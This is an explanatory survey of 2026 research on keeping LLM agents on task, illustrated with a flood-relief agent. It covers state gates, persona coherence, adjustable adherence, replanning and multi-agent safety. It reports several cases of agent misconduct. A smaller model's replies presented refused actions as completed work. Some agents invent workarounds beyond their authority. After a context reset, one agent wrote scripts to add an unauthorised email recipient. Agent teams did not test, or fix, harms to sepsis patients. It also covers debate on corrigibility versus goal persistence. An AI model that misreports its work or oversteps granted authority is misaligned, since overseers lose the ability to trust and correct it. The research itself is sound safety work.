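In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) measured the effect of constraining an agent more or less firmly, with the task and model held constant. Their agent ran a procurement project with steps such as choosing a vendor and obtaining an insurance certificate. Over 44 turns, a scripted user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one and changed what others depended on. The user also set traps, such as mentioning a finished step without asking the agent to repeat it.

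The state of the task is the status of every step. A step is cancelled if the user has dropped it, done if a receipt proves that the agent carried it out, blocked if it depends on a step that isn't done, and otherwise open. The researchers compared four ways of using this information:

1. With the transcript alone, the agent reads the project brief and the conversation, and has to work out each status itself.
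2. With a checklist, the harness also shows the agent the exact status of every step on every turn.
3. With directives, software works out which step the user means and adds one line that tells the agent what to do, for example that the step is already done.
4. With enforcement, the agent receives the same directive, and a gate refuses any action that the status forbids.

An episode counted as a success only if the agent did every step it should have done, exactly once unless the user ordered a repeat, and nothing else. These are the success rates over 128 episodes with ten-step projects:

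| Method | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B, reasoning before each reply | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| Checklist | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| Directives | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| Enforcement | 98% | 95% | 98% |

Directives worked better than the checklist, even though the checklist was always accurate and the directives relied on a state that the agent's own model had extracted from the brief. In one episode, the user mentioned the insurance certificate again after the agent had obtained it. With the checklist, the agent replied that the step was already marked as done, then repeated it anyway. With a directive, it confirmed the earlier result and stopped. For the flood agent, a line such as "Convoy 14: approved route closed, request a new approval" should therefore work better than a status table that leaves the agent to work out the next step.

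It is less certain that enforcement outperforms directives. The main scoring counted a reply as an action if it quoted a step's code, even in a refusal. When Zhang and colleagues excluded such refusals, the difference between enforcement and directives was no longer statistically significant for the larger model.

Reasoning before each reply narrowed the gap mostly by raising the lower scores. A model that reasons may work out from the transcript that a step is already finished. It also follows directives more reliably. In larger projects, Qwen3-235B followed 97.0% of the directives on trap turns with reasoning and 94.8% without. Reasoning could do little to improve enforcement, which doesn't depend on the model following directives and whose remaining errors came mostly from steps the agent left undone.

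Reasoning stopped helping when the brief omitted the sentence saying that each step happens only once. When given the transcript, Qwen3-235B then succeeded in 27% of episodes without reasoning and 29% with it. It treated each new mention of a finished step as a new order, and reasoning didn't lead it to infer the missing rule. With reasoning, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model, succeeded in all 32 episodes when the brief included the sentence and in 16 when it didn't.

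Agents also did better with a record they wrote themselves. When Qwen3-235B kept its own list of finished and cancelled steps, it succeeded in 70% of episodes, compared with 55% with the accurate checklist, even though nobody corrected its list. The researchers suggest that writing down a status commits a model to it more strongly than reading it does. The agent still repeated finished steps 21 to 27 times per 128 episodes, so such a list isn't reliable enough for approvals.

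### When enforcement prevents adaptation

A gate can make mistakes when its record of the task is wrong, which is most likely when the plan changes. The models extracted the original dependencies between steps almost perfectly, but they recorded the changed dependencies correctly in only 81% to 98% of cases. Across ten sets of episodes with enforcement, the agent left out 68 steps it should have done, and the gate had wrongly marked 35 of them as blocked. After the bridge collapses, the harness could make the same mistake by still requiring "bridge open" for every delivery to shelter 5, including deliveries by the southern road.

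Even a few errors in the record greatly reduce success. When the researchers deliberately corrupted the gate's state, success fell from 98% to 72% with an average of 0.8 errors per episode, and to 41% with an average of 1.9.

The software also has to identify which step a request refers to. When another model reworded the user's requests, the software identified the right step on about 97.6% of turns. Success fell from 92% to 58% with directives and from 100% to 78% with enforcement, but did not change significantly with the transcript or the checklist. A wrong directive is worse than none because an obedient agent follows it. The researchers recommend that a gate show which step it has identified and ask the user when it can't identify one.

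The harness must also tell the agent when an action has been refused. With the smaller model, 70 of 86 replies containing a refused action read as if the work had been done. Notifying the agent in the same turn eliminated these false reports without changing the success rate. Without this notice, the flood agent might tell shelter 5 that its insulin is on the way when the gate has just stopped the truck.

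Enforcement helped with airline customer service, where the gate could apply written policy to recorded facts. On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, which simulates customers with requests such as changing a booking, a gate built from the airline's policy raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54%. The 95% confidence interval for the gain was 4 to 26 percentage points. The gate also reduced the share of episodes in which the agent made a wrongful change to the airline's records from 54% to 35%, and none of the remaining wrongful changes broke a rule that the gate enforced.

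Showing the agent the state alone raised the success rate to 52%, so most of the improvement may not require refusals. The gate made no difference to Qwen3.6-35B, which in only 3.5% of episodes attempted a change that the gate could catch.

Enforcement lowered scores on PM-Bench, which tests whether an agent remembers to act when a certain cue appears. The cue is in free text, so the gate had to judge whether the time to act had come. With Qwen3.6-35B, a gate based on this judgement refused about 22 actions per run, 17 of which were due. It scored 0.55, compared with 0.63 for the transcript and 0.72 for the checklist. Qwen3-235B also did best without a gate, scoring 0.77 with the record displayed and 0.70 to 0.72 with the gates.

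The collapsed bridge requires both kinds of decision. A gate can enforce the rule that convoy 14's new route needs approval, because the register records whether approval was given. But if a driver writes that water has reached the kerb, deciding whether the southern road is unsafe requires a judgement about the text. The harness should show that message to the agent, and perhaps to a person, rather than let a second model block every convoy on that road.

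Even a gate with a perfect record can permit unwanted initiative. In a version of the test with real software tools, Qwen3.6-35B, when asked for a blocked step, sometimes carried out its prerequisites and then the step itself. Each action was valid in that order, so the gate allowed it. A stricter gate that admitted only the requested step raised success from 88% to 96%. In a procurement project where the user answers every turn, the stricter gate does little harm. In the flood mission, the agent may need to check the southern road before anyone asks it to, so the stricter gate would suit dispatches but not enquiries.

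### Separating what stays fixed from what may change

Research on fictional characters faces a similar problem, since a believable character keeps its personality but reacts to events. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Persona Consistency*, call this combination Dynamic Persona Coherence. They represent a character by an identity I, which never changes, and a state A, which changes with each event E:

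Aₜ = f(Aₜ₋₁, Eₜ, I).

The identity appears in the formula because the same event affects different people differently. The coherence score is the lower of two scores, one for preserving the identity and one for reacting appropriately:

coherence = min(identity score, adaptation score).

If the flood agent scored 1.0 for keeping its rules and 0.2 for responding to the collapse, its average would be 0.6 but its minimum would be 0.2. When the minimum is used, a high score on one measure can't make up for a low score on the other.

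In the full system, the changing state consists of a mood, which can shift quickly, and levels of purpose and stress, which change more slowly. A model estimates how each event changes them, and the prompt for the next reply includes the result. A critic then scores the reply, and a corrector uses stored examples of good replies to rewrite any reply that scores below 0.6.

The researchers tested five characters over about 100 to 150 turns in which successes gave way to setbacks. With ordinary fixed descriptions, the characters scored 0.95 for identity but only 0.57 for mood. The full system raised these scores to 1.00 and 0.98 and raised overall coherence from 0.73 to 0.92. Tracking the state accounted for 85% of the overall gain, and correction for the rest. The characters with fixed descriptions therefore failed far more often by not reacting than by losing their personality.

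The comparison is biased towards the new system, because its prompts contained the updated state while the ordinary prompts kept every character's mood at neutral. GPT-4o also estimated the state and judged the replies, although the new system still did better under two other judges. The experiment supports keeping a separate record of what has changed, but it is much easier to express the right mood while keeping a fixed identity than to replan a relief operation while following a fixed doctrine.

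*Emergi-PersonaOS* (2026) adds a way to make lasting changes to a character. While the character responds to a situation, only its current state changes, and the active version of its beliefs stays fixed. Events can later lead to proposed revisions of those beliefs, which go through a behavioural test and enter a version history. The flood agent could likewise record the collapsed bridge at once, but a new standing rule, such as inspecting every bridge before use, would wait for the duty officer's approval.

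### Inertia

The changing part can also be made slower to change. Subaharan (2026), in *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, kept a numerical record of an agent's emotional tone outside the model and described it in the prompt on each turn. If a is the current state, â is the tone of the latest exchange and u is the speed of change, the update is

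u′ = μu + (1 − μ)(â − a),

a′ = a + u′.

The inertia μ determines how much of the previous movement continues. Suppose the state is at rest at 0 when the tone of the exchanges changes to 1 and stays there. The second and third columns below follow from the formula, and the last gives Subaharan's experimental result.

| Inertia μ | Turns until the state reaches 1 | Highest value afterwards | Runs that recovered |
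|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1.48 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.95 | 7 | 1.70 | 0 of 5 |

In the experiment, a 25-turn conversation became hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. A run counted as recovered if the tracked tone became positive again after its lowest point. With inertia μ at 0 or 0.8, every run recovered at turn 14, so moderate inertia didn't delay recovery. With μ at 0.95, the tone was still negative at the end.

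Inertia made the agent's tone harder to reverse suddenly, but it also made the swings larger, as the formula predicts, because a state with momentum overshoots. Agents with no stored state didn't recover by this measure either, but their tone had stayed near zero throughout, so they had little to recover from. The study used one scripted conversation and one 7-billion-parameter model, and it measured the stored tone, not whether the agent kept to a role.

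A simpler method is to limit how far the state can move in one turn. *AgentGroupChat* (2024) kept its simulated characters' basic personality and objectives fixed, and limited how much the strength of their beliefs could change per round. Such a limit slows change without building up momentum.

Inertia of either kind suits noisy quantities. The flood agent could smooth its estimate of how much food a shelter uses, since one hurried report may be wrong. It should not smooth changes in the bridge's status or orders from the duty officer, because these have to take full effect on the next turn.

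### Adjustable adherence

An operator might also want to control how strongly the agent follows an instruction. *DIAL* (2026) makes this possible, but it requires training a small adapter for each base model while the model's own parameters stay frozen. The adapter for Gemma-2-9B has 20.6 million parameters. Training took about four hours on one H200 processor. Afterwards, the operator can supply a new instruction and choose how strongly the agent follows it without training again.

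The adapter learns to imitate a combination of two predictions for the next token, one made with the instruction and one without:

p_α ∝ p_without^(1−α) × p_with^α.

At α = 1, the combined prediction is the model's ordinary prediction with the instruction. Suppose the next word is either "hold" or "dispatch", and the instruction is an approval rule that raises the probability of "hold" from 0.2 to 0.6. The combined probability of "hold" is then about 0.38 at α = 0.5 and 0.9 at α = 2.

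On Gemma-2-9B, the adapter raised the average persona score from 12.0 without any instruction to 76.4 at α = 1 and 91.4 at α = 2, close to the 92.5 with an ordinary prompt. It was less effective for instructions that a program can check, such as replying in a set format. At α = 2, the adapter alone satisfied all the instructions in 53.8% of test prompts, compared with 72.8% for an ordinary prompt and 77.4% for both together. On Qwen2.5-7B, adding the adapter at α = 2 to an ordinary prompt lowered the rate from 72.3% to 70.1%.

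The method therefore suits instructions that can be followed to varying degrees, such as how brief or formal a report should be. An approval rule has to be followed every time, but even at α = 2 the agent in the example would dispatch the convoy one time in ten.

The right strength may also depend on the situation. *Enhancing Persona Following at Decoding Time via Dynamic Importance Estimation* (2026) describes a method that estimates how much each of a character's attributes matters in the current scene and weights it to match as the model generates text, without fine-tuning. This gives the model more freedom when an attribute is irrelevant, as does steering that adapts at each token. But it also makes the strength of a rule depend on an automatic estimate, which is a poor basis for rules that must always hold.

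### Replanning as constraints appear

An agent that is free to change its plan can still replan badly. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 307 household tasks, such as removing wrinkles from a suit. In the main test, each task had hidden constraints, on average about 20 concerning the world and 22 concerning the user. For example, the house might have no iron, and the user might worry about tools that generate high heat. The agent learned of a constraint only when it proposed a plan that violated it, and then had to revise the plan.

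GPT-5, an old model by late 2026, did best of ten models. In 67.75% of tasks, it produced a plan that satisfied every constraint and would probably work. Gemini 3.1 Pro satisfied the constraints slightly more often than GPT-5 (91.2% against 89.6%), but its overall success rate was only 34.5% because many of its permitted plans would not have worked. A flood agent could likewise respond to the collapse with a plan that follows every rule but fails to get insulin to shelter 5.

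Forgetting the constraints explains only part of the failure. When the researchers listed all the constraints revealed so far on every turn, the share of valid plans typically rose by 5 to 15 percentage points, but success rose by less than 3 points for three of the four models tested. Repeating the constraints thus helps an agent obey them but doesn't help it find an alternative that works.

Feedback on a plan's weaknesses did the opposite, raising success by about 10 points but lowering the share of plans that satisfied all the constraints by about 20 points for two proprietary models and 40 for two open ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models focused on the newest criticism and neglected earlier requirements. An urgent message about the insulin could lead the flood agent to neglect its approval rule in the same way, so the harness should check the whole revised plan, not only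 the part that changed.

The most successful models also ran into the most constraints per turn, perhaps because they tried more varied plans. Exploring this way is harmless when the agent only describes a plan, but dangerous when it has to act to find the limits. The flood agent should be free to propose several detours, and the harness should check them against the rules before any truck moves.

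### Holding firm to a mistaken goal

Sticking firmly to its role makes an agent predictable. The deputy can make plans knowing that the agent will never dispatch without approval, and a shelter manager can't talk it into an exception. But the same firmness is harmful when the assignment is wrong. If rescuers have already moved everyone out of shelter 6, an agent that rigidly follows its original goal will send trucks to an empty building.

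Menon and colleagues raise a more serious objection. They argue that deceptive or manipulative agents are currently less dangerous because agents cannot pursue goals steadily over long contexts. An agent that resists drift may also lack corrigibility, the readiness to let people correct or stop it. They did not test this concern. It applies most clearly to general persistence, which would also help an agent pursue a harmful goal of its own, whereas a gate on convoys would not.

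Their experiments suggest that a model can resist pressure and still accept correction. GPT-5.1 and the Gemini models kept their goal under pressure from stakeholders but switched when the system prompt changed. The researchers changed the prompt without telling the models, so those that kept pursuing the old goal may have missed the change. That would still be a failure, but an explicit announcement might prevent it.

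The dispute narrows if the agent is strict about who may change its goal and less strict about the goal itself. The flood agent would then ignore new priorities from the shelter manager but accept them at once from the deputy. This solves the problem only when the authorised person knows the goal is wrong. The deputy may not have heard that shelter 6 is empty, so the agent must also always report facts that undermine its goal. If the deputy gives a harmful order, an agent that accepts all authorised changes will carry it out unless another rule forbids it.

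### Asking again when the task changes

An agent may exceed its authority while still pursuing a legitimate goal. Soto (2026), in *When One Task Becomes Another*, describes agents that invent workarounds beyond the authority granted for the original task. She proposes external reauthorisation, in which the surrounding system decides whether a new action is permitted when the task changes materially, instead of leaving the decision to an agent intent on finishing. For an agent assigned to deliver insulin, taking a different road may still be part of the original task, but arranging an airlift is a different task with the same purpose.

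Operators have to decide in advance which changes count as material. In *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, Zeltser (2026) recommends recording an agent's authority separately for each kind of action, along with the person responsible for it and the date the permission expires. The flood agent's permission to choose routes might expire when the road authority closes a major bridge, which would force a new decision even if the agent didn't notice that one was needed.

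Another natural time to check an agent is after a break in its memory. Zava (2026), in *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks*, proposes treating the first turn after a reset or compaction as a new session, with the harness reloading the task and its limits before the agent can use any tool. Zava cites an OpenAI report from October 2026 about an agent that lost its context during a task. The agent then took up an unrelated, malicious email task and wrote scripts to add an unauthorised recipient to a message, but never ran them.

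Reauthorisation takes time. Suppose the collapse forces 12 convoys onto new routes and the deputy needs 20 minutes for each decision. If the agent sends 12 requests and the deputy handles them one at a time, the last convoy waits four hours. If the agent first asks for one decision on the southern road, the deputy can settle the main question in 20 minutes and then check the individual convoys much faster.

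For minor changes, asking can take more time than it saves. If a wrong detour delays a truck by six hours and the agent chooses wrongly 2% of the time, the expected delay is 0.02 × 6 = 0.12 hours, or about seven minutes. That is less than the 20-minute wait, so the operators might let the agent choose among roads the deputy has already approved. The same calculation doesn't justify skipping approval of a convoy, because the doctrine puts approval ahead of every deadline.

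The operators can reduce the delay further by authorising likely changes in advance, for example by approving the southern road as a fallback on day one. They can also narrow the role itself. For role-playing agents, *Deep Persona* (2026) recommends limited responsibilities and reacting to others instead of taking the lead. A narrower role leaves the agent fewer decisions in which to drift, but it sends more of them to the deputy, and waiting for the deputy may cause the longest delay when a bridge collapses.

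### Why well-behaved agents can make an unsafe team

Keeping every agent within its role doesn't ensure that anyone is responsible for the whole mission. After the collapse, the road agent might correctly report that it can't reach shelter 5, the air cell's agent correctly wait for a request, and the depot's agent correctly keep the insulin in storage. If nobody has the job of turning the report into a request, the shelter gets no insulin.

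*Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that good decisions by individual agents can add up to a poor result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving the same job to one Claude agent and to a team of nine (a project manager and eight programmers), all running on the same model.

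One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average, but it could not do both. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 patients at $4,000 each. Even if the program discharged the other 73 at $500 each, the average would be $1,445, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

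The teams chose less safety than the single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's general ability or from its behaviour on another task.

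The researchers had a judge model read the transcripts to find out why single agents did better than teams. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, to discover that it would harm patients, and to try to fix the harm once they had discovered it. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task, across all five models, from 24 points to about 4, which was no longer statistically significant. The judge had each run's outcome in advance, which could have influenced its reading, although it had to quote evidence. The same behaviours explained much less of the difference on the news task.

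Srinivasan and colleagues call the pattern diffusion of responsibility. They note that staying within an assigned task is often sensible, since an agent that acts beyond its scope can also cause harm. Methods that hold agents to their roles may strengthen the habit of staying within the task. The experiment did not vary how firmly the agents kept to their roles, so it doesn't show how large that effect would be.

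Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped with some models. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and name one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. On the sepsis task, combining the two raised the share of cases caught by about 32 percentage points over the ordinary team, compared with 26 for the safety lead alone and 15 for the specification alone.

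The safety lead is also a role, with a wider boundary than the others, so the remedy is compatible with controlling each agent separately. In the flood mission, the deputy could assign one agent to check that every shelter has a workable supply route. That agent would need permission to read the records of the road, air and depot agents, and to request a helicopter directly from the air cell. The road agent still could not book a helicopter.
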